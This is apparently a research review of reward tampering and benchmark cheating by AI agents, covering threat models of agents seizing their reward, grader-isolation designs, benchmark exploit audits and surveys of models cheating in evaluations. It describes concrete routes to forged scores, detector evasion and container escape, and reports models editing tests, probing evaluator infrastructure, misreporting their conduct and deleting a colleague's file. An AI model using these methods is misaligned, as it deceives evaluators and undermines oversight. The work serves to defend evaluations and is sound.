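1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person. The main objection comes from Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", which the hosts explained with dogs. A breeder who always breeds from the best performer in a litter gets dogs that are good at the task, although no dog ever learns that a selection took place. Training might likewise produce skilled agents that do not pursue reward. Cohen replied that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat the score as evidence of what to do. The reply is weaker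 for a coding agent, which has written instructions and often sees no score while it works.

2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a cheap test when the answer matters. Cohen has designed a "pessimistic" agent for which this fails. The essay also allows that it could fail by accident when developers keep an agent's behaviour close to that of people, as some already do, but Cohen expects this practice to become much less useful once agents generally outperform people.

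3. The agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. A chess program probably has one, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that simulates chess. A coding agent has no such excuse, since its work already requires it to understand files, processes and test programs. One host suggested covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen answered that the agent could simply learn "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the cancel button".

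4. Experiments are possible and cheap. They are neither for a chess program with about twenty legal moves. They are also relatively expensive for a myopic agent, which considers only its next few rewards and has little time to profit from what it learns. Cohen thinks that many developers will nevertheless want agents that plan far ahead.

5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably manage it. Cohen's exception is a design that seals the agent and its human operator in a box for the length of each episode, with tripwires that end the episode if the seal is in danger. A proved monitor challenges the same assumption, because David and colleagues' theorem is a theoretical argument that certain actions cannot get through.

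6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win. The hosts objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and that several equally capable agents might hold one another back. Cohen expects such agents to cooperate at people's expense, but makes no claim about agents that are only as capable as humans.

The catastrophe that Cohen predicts requires all six assumptions. The first four are enough to conclude that the agent would experiment on its own reward signal, which is the conclusion that matters most to an evaluator.

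Cohen's essay also criticises current-reward-function optimisation, calling reward function tampering a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world, because an agent that already knows its reward function need not model that function as changeable. Input tampering would remain a problem, and Cohen considers the belief-based remedy unworkable in general because people would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. The two sides therefore disagree about which kind of tampering is the harder problem, but neither expects a fixed reward function to be enough.

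### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how the agent gets its feedback. A supervisor rates how desirable an action is overall, including its long-term effects, and the agent aims only for the highest immediate rating. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, the rule that gives every action a probability. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

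Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives next. An ordinary learner gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose an agent with decoupled approval tampers half the time. The extra 10 points are added equally often when the agent asks about work and when it asks about tampering, so the average rating is 6 for work and 5 for tampering. Work still rates one point higher, so the agent learns to work.

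This depends on a condition. The rating that the agent observes must have the form

δ(s, k) + c_s′

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true rating of action k in state s, and c_s′ is an error that may depend on the state s′ that the agent's other action has produced, but not on k. The error's average effect on learning is then E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k|s)]. The second factor is the average push that a constant rating would give the policy π. It is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to one and cannot rise together.

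The condition fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions". An action of this kind raises ratings only for questions about itself. Uesato and colleagues think the condition is too strong for many real settings but suspect a weaker one would be enough.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment where the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the Unlock Door task, the agent should gather small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor to open a door and collect a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored and true feedback ever differed by more than 10. They used two standard learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy gradients adjust the probabilities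 of actions directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards, outside the blocks' influence | 6% | 14.8 |

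The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from using approval, without decoupling. An agent that looks only one step ahead does not try to create chances to tamper, although it takes those it encounters. The ratings also came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is a far better supervisor than most developers will have.

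Coding tasks are less favourable. Because the grader usually has to run the agent's code, the agent has an opportunity to tamper on almost every route to a score, and it cannot ask about a change without that change's code running. If that code forges a pass, only the submission that contains it benefits, which is the self-aggrandizing case that the condition excludes.

### Ability and gain

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event only if it can cause the event and would gain from it. A perfect monitor would remove the agent's ability to affect the reward function, and with it the incentive to tamper. A monitor with a gap only makes tampering less likely to succeed. An agent that finds the gap can still gain from tampering, and training may reward it for looking.

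The penalised agent in REALab is an example. Its detector was a neural network that ended the episode when it judged tampering likely. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary learner that had never trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. The detector was a fallible judge of behaviour and not a reference monitor, but training would also push an agent to exploit any gap in a reference monitor's mediation. Everitt and colleagues expect that isolating or encrypting the reward process will not keep up indefinitely with more capable agents.

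Incentive designs leave the agent able to tamper but remove what it would gain by tampering, and they work only for a particular kind of learner. Current-reward-function optimisation needs an agent that can find out what score an imagined future would get. Everitt and colleagues think most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could adopt it fairly easily, but that this may be harder for algorithms without such a model. In an evaluation, it would also make the test data hard to keep secret, because an agent that could query the grader without limit could work out the hidden data. Decoupled approval needs accurate ratings, and the condition on errors must hold. Both designs also have to be in place during training, so an evaluator who receives a finished model can add a monitor but can't add either design.

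The experiments on both designs used agents that move around simulated spaces, not language models, and Cohen and colleagues analysed an idealised agent. A related method, MONA, combines myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval, the first half of Uesato and colleagues' design. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by language-model agents.

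More direct evidence that language models can tamper comes from a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The researchers trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but neither retraining them against gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. According to the review, the training was artificial, and it is uncertain whether models would do the same under natural conditions.

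## Audits of benchmarks, evaluation software and run logs

Auditors have found serious vulnerabilities in many ordinary benchmarks, whose developers, unlike Denison and colleagues, did not intend models to game them. Audits of benchmark software, which check whether an agent could tamper with its score, have produced very different numbers from audits of past run logs, which check whether agents did so.

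### BenchJack

BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, is a coding agent that audits benchmarks. A control program runs it through three stages inside a container. First, it reads the benchmark's source code to find where an evaluation begins, which functions score the work, where the answers are, and where the grader handles material that the tested agent controls. Next, it checks for each of the eight flaw classes and records every suspected flaw with its location, severity and affected tasks. Conventional code scanners help it find simple patterns, such as a grader that executes text from the agent, but they are poor at finding logic errors. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program that earns the highest score it can without solving any task, and keeps improving it.

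The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use the default agent or a minimal one. It may rely only on what a model could see and do during a real evaluation. Part of the attack on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, stretches this rule because the same stand-in model serves as both the agent and the language model that judges its answers. In a real evaluation, this could happen only if the evaluator used one model for both roles.

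Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. It produced a working exploit for each benchmark, and nine of the exploits got near-perfect scores. The exploit for AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, scored below 90% overall but passed every task in the database part. The table sorts the main flaws by the requirement that each benchmark failed to meet.

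| Main flaw | Benchmarks | Missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench | Tamperproof |
| Grader executes what the agent supplies | NetArena, AgentBench | Tamperproof |
| Grader trusts output that the agent can influence | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld | Complete mediation |
| Answers within the agent's reach | MLE-bench, WebArena | Complete mediation |
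| Weak string matching | WebArena | None (weak test) |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | MLE-bench | None (weak test) |

The two benchmarks with weak tests also exposed their answers, so all ten had at least one serious flaw that access control could address. But the classes overlap. Wang and colleagues also use SWE-bench Verified as an example of missing isolation.

In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real bugs in open-source software. The evaluation harness restores the test files before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But it leaves other files the agent added, and code in those files can change the results the test program reports. FrontierSWE reads the reward from a file in a directory the agent could already write to. MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, does not fail closed. If a submission crashes the scoring function, the grader records a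 missing score, which later steps do not treat as a failure. AgentBench violates the principle of least privilege because its database component has administrator rights and control over the host's containers, although comparing answers requires neither.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, but this number is a poor measure of how much an agent could gain, because most of the flaws affect either a single task or a whole benchmark. Missing isolation was less common than some other classes of flaw, but it usually exposed every task at once, whereas dozens of flaws in individual tasks would barely change the total score. The ten exploits confirm only the flaws they use, so the others rest on a language model's judgement.

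Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks, and ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues blame the original designs, because a patch to the code cannot separate an agent and a grader that share an environment. Anderson's panel had reached a similar conclusion in 1972 about systems whose designers had ignored security.

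In the four benchmarks where repairs worked well (AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena), three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10%, and to zero for OSWorld and WebArena. This share does not measure whether the patched graders still accept all honest work, and stricter checks can cause them to reject some of it.

Wang and colleagues turned the flaw classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One of the simplest checks is to run an agent that gives only empty responses. If it scores points on any task, the evaluation logic has a flaw.

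### Where evaluation frameworks run the agent's code

Many benchmarks run on a shared framework, which largely determines how well the grader is isolated. Houlamy and colleagues compared the common frameworks, but they also built a competing framework, SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers and the verdict outside any environment that the agent's code can reach. Their criteria naturally favour that design. Where each framework runs the agent's code is a more neutral point of comparison, because anyone can check it in the software.

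| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked | A scorer on the host, outside the sandbox |
| SWE-bench's evaluation harness | A fresh container with the agent's changes | The test log from that container |
| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code in the same container, under another user account |
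| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | A scorer that relies on measurements from that machine |
| Harbor, shared container (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | The agent's container | Tests in the same container |
| Harbor, separate grader (DeepSWE 1.1) | A separate environment with the agent's changes | Tests in that environment |
| Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The grader's container, under an account with few rights | A grader in the same container |

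Inspect AI's scorer is beyond the agent's reach. But when a task requires running the agent's code, the scorer usually runs it in the sandbox where the agent worked, so files, tools and processes the agent left there can tamper with the evidence used for scoring.

SWE-bench's fresh container removes leftover processes, but the agent's code runs there during the tests and can write to the log that determines the verdict. The developers acknowledge in a note in their code that a submission can print passing results. The evaluation harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses user accounts to separate the agent from the scoring code, so its protection depends on correct file permissions and on the operating system that enforces them.

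Test cases can also interfere with one another. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a program that works in two programming languages. The tests run both versions in the same environment, so the first can tamper with the second before it runs. Houlamy and colleagues found that a program with a useless second version could pass.

Harbor's developers added the Rewardkit Worker in October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. Like SplitBench, the Worker is based on the idea that submitted code should not report its own result. But the expected answers stay in the container where that code runs, protected only by file permissions. Each task's author must choose to use the Worker and decide what to trust, and a grader that relies on the submitted program's exit code can still accept a false success. The design does leave authors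 more freedom in how they write tests.

Houlamy and colleagues conclude that, of the frameworks they compared, only SplitBench's design prevents forged results, interference between test cases, and output crafted to attack the grader. They concede that no framework, including their own, fully prevents an agent from misusing network services it is allowed to reach. BenchJack's results independently support part of their comparison, since SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that a single round of patches could not secure.

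### What agents did in past runs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its own evaluation logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman summarised the results in December 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can meet this definition without breaking a stated rule or knowing that its solution was unwelcome. According to CAISI's *Background*, the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

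CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so three language models reviewed each one. The models received a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, examples of what did and did not count as cheating, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* reports only cases with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked every reported success.

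| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs with a successful case |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

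These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases. With each successful method in the table, models either found the answers or satisfied weak tests, and did not tamper with a grader. One weak test was on CVE-Bench, where the grader checked whether the server had stopped responding, but not why.

CAISI found in the logs that GPT-5, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 had all attempted to tamper with SWE-bench Verified by editing test files. Every attempt failed because the evaluation harness restores those files before grading. BenchJack, which could study the source code beforehand, got around this protection by using files that the harness does not restore.

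One successful case is harder to classify. The model o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made an assertion (a check that a program makes on itself) fail, and it disabled the assertion instead. Houlamy and colleagues list this as tampering with acceptance checks. But the assertion belonged to the program under repair, not to the tests, so the case also shows that the tests were too weak to detect its removal.

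The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat as well as successes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. It defined cheating as using a shortcut or workaround that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The models had to attack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string. AISI did not prompt them to cheat, and a language model reviewed all their reasoning and actions. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

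Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

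AISI also tested two methods that take less work than reviewing whole runs, which were asking models about their conduct and reading their written reasoning. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. An evaluator who relied on either method would therefore miss many cases.

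The highest cheating rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%, so models from one developer can differ widely. The UK institute found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training are an important influence.

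### Why the rates differ so much

The three organisations measured different things, so their figures do not form a trend.

| | CAISI | AISI | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Unintended solutions that succeeded | Attempts to break the rules or leave the task's scope | Cheating, including crossing boundaries |
| Share of what | All logs for a benchmark, models combined | Each model's runs | Each model's runs, averaged over scenarios |
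| Tasks | Coding and cybersecurity benchmarks | Cybersecurity | Ordinary agent work |
| Rates | 0.1% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 14.1% | 0.8% to 62.8% |

Which behavior an evaluator counts can change a rate from zero to more than half. On Cybench, all 14 models that CAISI tested tried to guess the hidden string in at least one task, and some guessed in most of their attempts. No guess was right, so none counts toward the 0.3%. The British figures do include guessed answers, according to the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Gray Swan's definition is broader still. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was using. That may be serious misconduct, but the agent did not tamper with a grader, so an evaluator concerned only with false scores would not count it.

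Rates also depend on which runs are counted. In five runs on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed the tests without a real fix, which is 0.2% of the logs from all the models but 1% of o4-mini's own 498 runs.

Some kinds of cheating are possible only with web access. On SWE-benchVerified, agents could look up newer versions of the code only because CAISI had given them internet access to install software. Other evaluators had run the same benchmark offline. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether agents should have internet access, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading other evaluators' logs. CAISI staff also cite a case in which Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, and models' performance fell by about 15%.

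CAISI now runs coding evaluations entirely offline. For cybersecurity tasks, it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents also had legitimate reasons to go online, such as reading documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that restrictions can prevent an evaluation from measuring what a model could do in realistic conditions. Working offline also doesn't stop an agent from finding answers already in its environment. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's revision history.

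The choice of tasks may matter most. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, which helps explain why its rate was so much higher than the others'. At the extreme, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built tasks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more, in contrast to the British finding. Such tests show what agents do when honest work cannot succeed, but do not predict how often agents cheat on tasks they can solve.

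Unclear rules also caused confusion. CAISI had not told models that looking up Cybench solutions was forbidden. For CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional information, even though it considered downloading the source code legitimate. CAISI has since rewritten the rules, which also reduced false alarms from the reviewing models.

### Agents that edit their own software

In all these evaluations, the agent had no legitimate reason to change the software that ran or graded it, but a self-improving agent does have one. It edits its own prompts, tools and control program, tries the new version on some tasks, and keeps it if the results are good. After many rounds, the agent may have rewritten much of the software that surrounds the language model. Researchers often call this software a harness. It differs from an evaluation harness, though the two may share code in these systems.

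Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined whether the edits improve the agent or only its recorded results. They classify each bad edit by the operation it affects and the obligation it violates. The five operations are running a version, evaluating it, selecting versions to keep, recording results, and passing material on to later rounds. The seven obligations are:

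- a measurement must support the conclusion drawn from it;
- a record must match what happened;
- each computation or decision must follow its proper procedure;
- actions must stay within the permitted boundaries;
- protected files and data must remain intact;
- each item must carry its correct source;
- every required item must be present.

In one example, two lines hidden in a larger change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves the result. The edit affects recording, so the record no longer matches what happened. The classification does not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the edit raised its score.

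To find out which language models could detect such edits, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into real changes from three self-improving systems. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. Sol was also the best of the prompted models at locating the bad edits, finding 86.7% of them and wrongly flagging 9.3% of their harmless counterparts. For the main audit, the researchers chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about 3% of the cost.

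They then used Luna to audit published runs of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its own software.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Total findings | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 145 | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 425 | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 166 | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 17 | 0.31 |
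| AFlow | 18.3% | 21 | 0.18 |

These findings come from a model and are not confirmed cases, and its error rate could inflate them considerably. If each round contained ten harmless edits and no tampering, and Luna independently flagged each edit with a probability of 6.3%, it would flag at least one edit in 48% of rounds. The real effect is probably smaller, because the researchers designed their harmless edits to resemble tampering and checked a sample of Luna's findings by hand. However, Luna missed a quarter of the planted edits. The term "tampering" is also broad here. Nearly half of AFlow's findings concern incorrect sources, which could include careless bookkeeping that raises no score.

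Some findings in DGM and HyperAgents came from edits made in the first ten rounds that were still present in the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. A false score can do lasting damage in these systems because it may determine which version all later ones descend from.

A reference monitor that forbade an agent to change its own software would stop the tampering, but also the self-improvement that the experiment is meant to study. Developers could instead lock only the parts that measure, select and record. For HyperAgents, where 59% of the findings concern evaluation, this might prevent many of them. It would help less with ADAS, where 42% of findings concern how the system runs a version, which the agent must be able to change. HyperAgents also lets agents improve the search process, so even a partial lock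 would remove something that its developers wanted to test.

### When an audit finds nothing

One working exploit proves that a grader fails a requirement, but an unsuccessful search for exploits does not prove that the grader meets every requirement. BenchJack's result of zero for OSWorld and WebArena means only that one coding agent found no further exploits after three rounds of repairs. A stronger attacker might still succeed, so Anderson's comment on tiger teams applies here too. Only a full analysis could establish complete mediation, and such an analysis is feasible only if the evaluation harness meets the verifiability requirement.

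Clean logs have a similar weakness. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind all its published capability results by hand and, to the best of their knowledge, no model cheated successfully in them, but they cannot rule out a method that nobody recognised. Unlike a failed attack, however, a log can be checked again when someone later learns what to look for. The developers of SWE-bench publish the logs of leaderboard entries. When users discovered that agents could find fixes in the revision history, others could use these logs to assess how much this had affected earlier scores.

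## Experiments that add protections to an existing grader

An audit can reveal a gap in a grader, but to measure how much a particular protection would help, researchers have to add it and compare results on the same tasks. Several groups did this in 2026, with protections that ranged from a sentence in the agent's instructions to a separate environment for the grader.

### Locking the grader and the test data

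*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied agents that train machine-learning models. The agent has to raise a model's accuracy, and the script that measures accuracy is in the same folder as the code the agent edits. The agent can therefore cheat by changing the script to report a higher accuracy, or by training the model on the test data.

The researchers compared four sets of rules. Under the first, the agent may read and change everything. Under the second, the evaluation harness scores the model with an untouched copy of the grader kept outside the folder, so the agent can still edit the script but gains nothing by it. The third leaves the grader editable but denies the training code access to the test data. The fourth combines the protections of the second and third. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences.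 The agents ran on two small open models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5 7B.

An attack script tried both ways of cheating in 120 runs for each model under each set of rules. The researchers also ran ordinary agents, which they prompted only to get a better score. The success rates were the same for both models.

| Rules | Script: changed the score | Script: used the test data | Ordinary agents: compromised runs |
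|---|---|---|---|
| Everything writable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Grader locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence of how strong the locks are, because the script tried only the two attacks that the locks were built to stop. The more useful result is that neither lock gave any protection against the other kind of cheating. A benchmark needs both locks, since locking the grader meets the tamperproof requirement for the score and locking the data falls under complete mediation.

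The ordinary agents changed the grader in half of their runs and never opened the test data during training. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the measuring script as attempted tampering, so some of these edits may have been clumsy and not aimed at the score. They also pooled two agent designs, so a rate of one half could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did.

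With a control agent that changed nothing, the two locks together added about 2% to the median running time, and the detectors raised no false alarms. With ordinary agents, locking the grader added 25% to 31%, because these agents triggered more evaluations and therefore more checks. Locking the data alone added only a few percent. The data lock intercepts file operations inside the training process, so it can miss a read by another program that the training code starts. Atinafu and Cohen suggest moving the check into the operating system.

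### Which kinds of isolation help most

BenchShield, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, adds checks to existing evaluation software. It rests on a model of the evaluation's life cycle, from the preparation of the environment to the release of logs and feedback. The model sets seven conditions for a trustworthy score:

- observation: the agent does not see hidden data;
- authority: the agent does not control anything that belongs to the scoring side;
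- handoff: only declared files pass from the agent to the grader;
- reward provenance: the score comes from the grader's own output;
- failure handling: the grader fails closed;
- release and reset: logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs neither reveal protected material nor affect later runs;
- adequacy: work that passes really does what the benchmark intended.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six conditions in a formal language and had a model checker explore every state of the design. Safe configurations never reached a forbidden state, and honest runs could still finish. The check verifies the design but not the software that implements it. The seventh condition, which includes the problem of weak tests, concerns meaning, so the model only records it as a question for a reviewer.

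To find out which conditions agents break in practice, three annotators reviewed 456 of more than 31,000 public runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. They found reward hacking, which includes tampering, copying answers and exploiting weak tests, in 314 runs (69%). This figure does not estimate how often agents cheat, because the researchers chose runs with complete records and the collection includes runs in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat.

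The 314 runs contained 419 separate exploits. Agents usually did honest work first. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Many exploits broke several conditions in turn. The most common sequences started with control over something on the scoring side and ended with a forged reward or a failure that counted as a pass. A grader that fails closed can therefore stop some attacks that have already bypassed another protection.

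Zheng and colleagues then worked out what each of six isolation measures would have prevented on its own. They call a task package exposed on a condition if at least one recorded exploit broke that condition. A measure removes the exposure only if it would have made every such exploit impossible.

| Measure | Exposed packages removed |
|---|---|
| Grader in a separate environment that receives only declared files | 82% to 95% on each of the first four conditions |
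| Grader's files hidden until grading | Most of the separate environment's effect on observation |
| Agent under an account with few rights | About half on observation and authority |
| Task files read-only | About a third on authority |
| System-call hardening (fewer requests to the operating system allowed) | 2% |
| Network blocked | 2% |

None of the six improved failure handling or adequacy, because these depend on how the grader interprets a result, not on who can reach it. According to the formal model, a separate environment should block observation, handoff and reward provenance completely. It fell short only on routes that the model treats as legitimate, such as an answer on the public web, a database the task lets the agent query, or a harmful payload inside a declared file.

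These percentages are probably optimistic, because nobody reran the agents with the measures in place, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another. The result for the network also depends on the collection, in which most exploits were local. On a benchmark with published solutions, the web can be by far the main route.

System-call hardening did little on average, but both packages it secured had involved escapes through the software that manages the container. Zheng and colleagues describe one such escape in a SkillsBench task based on Civilization VI. The agent had few rights and could not write to the folder that the grader reads. It found that the sandbox provider's management service accepted commands from inside the container without authentication, and it had the service write the answer to that folder, another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The grader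 rejected the file for other reasons, and the agent scored zero. No task file mentioned the service, so the task's author had no way of knowing that it was part of the trusted computing base.

### Records from outside the agent

BenchShield first searches the task files for possible exploits. This search recovered 77% to 100% of the complete exploit sequences, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack. Because a gap in a task does not prove that an agent used it, BenchShield also records events during the run, such as file access, the handoff and the source of the reward.

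The researchers tested the second stage on 60 tasks for which the files alone were inconclusive. They planned three runs per task: an honest run with no exposed route, an honest run that left an exposed route unused, and a replay of a recorded exploit. Of these 180 runs, 144 were possible. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of them (87.5%), and 96% of its verdicts were correct. Counting the 18 abstentions as errors lowers its accuracy to 84%. It wrongly flagged three honest runs but did not label any exploit as clean.

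Zheng and colleagues contrast this with a language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the final outcome, and was right 36% of the time. But the transcript test differed in using 40 runs and asking only for a yes or no. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so a score well below that suggests not only that transcripts lack evidence but also that the model and the annotators disagreed about what counts as reward hacking.

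BenchShield's 96% also depends on language models, because six auditing agents interpret whatever the records leave unclear. In one task, the agent had to write a program that plans a robot's movements. When the grader ran the submitted program, the program altered the simulator's description of the robot so that almost any movement succeeded. The records showed the agent writing only its own files, because the forbidden change happened during grading. One of the auditing agents caught the change by reading the submission.

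The mechanical part of a verdict takes less than two minutes and needs no language model. With the auditors, each run costs $5 to $10. Tasks must be in the format of BenchFlow, the evaluation software that BenchShield extends. The extension has about 34,000 lines of code, nearly four times as many as seL4 has in C, but only some are in the trusted computing base.

### Repairing graders in rounds

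A benchmark's developers can also repair its flaws one at a time. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common such flaws are. They told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code, and found 323 tasks (16%) that at least one model could pass by cheating. The share is uncertain because a later paper by an overlapping group reports the same number of successful attacks, 3,632, but counts 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first paper counts 13 vulnerable tasks out of 89 and the later one counts 47.

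Zhong and colleagues' method repeats three steps, because many tasks had several independent flaws and one patch would not have been enough. A "hacker" model tries to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" patches the grader against the attack, and a "solver" checks that honest work still passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. Tasks that use the same evaluation software share patches. The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, and the hacker could read the grader's code. Stronger models then attacked the repaired graders without seeing the code.

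On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the patches cut the measured attack success rates to zero, but the final grader also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini's attack success rate had been 62% when it received descriptions of known attacks and 76% when it did not, and Opus's unaided rate had been 61%. Attack rates alone could not have revealed the problem, because a grader that rejects everything also blocks every attack. To save effort, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. It did not use the standard way of compiling such programs, so it still passed after the patches blocked that method. When the fixer relaxed two of the defences, honest success returned to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, and the attacks still failed.

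On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a language model acted as solver. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but the rate for attacks based on published descriptions fell only from 50% to 39%. Honest attempts succeeded 65% of the time, down from 76%. For a task that involves debugging a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate results with a reference. The test stopped forged results but also rejected valid solutions that had changed the formula slightly.

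The published attacks kept working because all eight take over software that the grader depends on, and the tests still ran in the agent's own container. In a variant where the hacker could not read the grader's code, repair raised the success rate of published attacks from 43% to 51%, counting only successes that a language model confirmed as real exploits. Zhong and colleagues think the patches had added software that these attacks could use.

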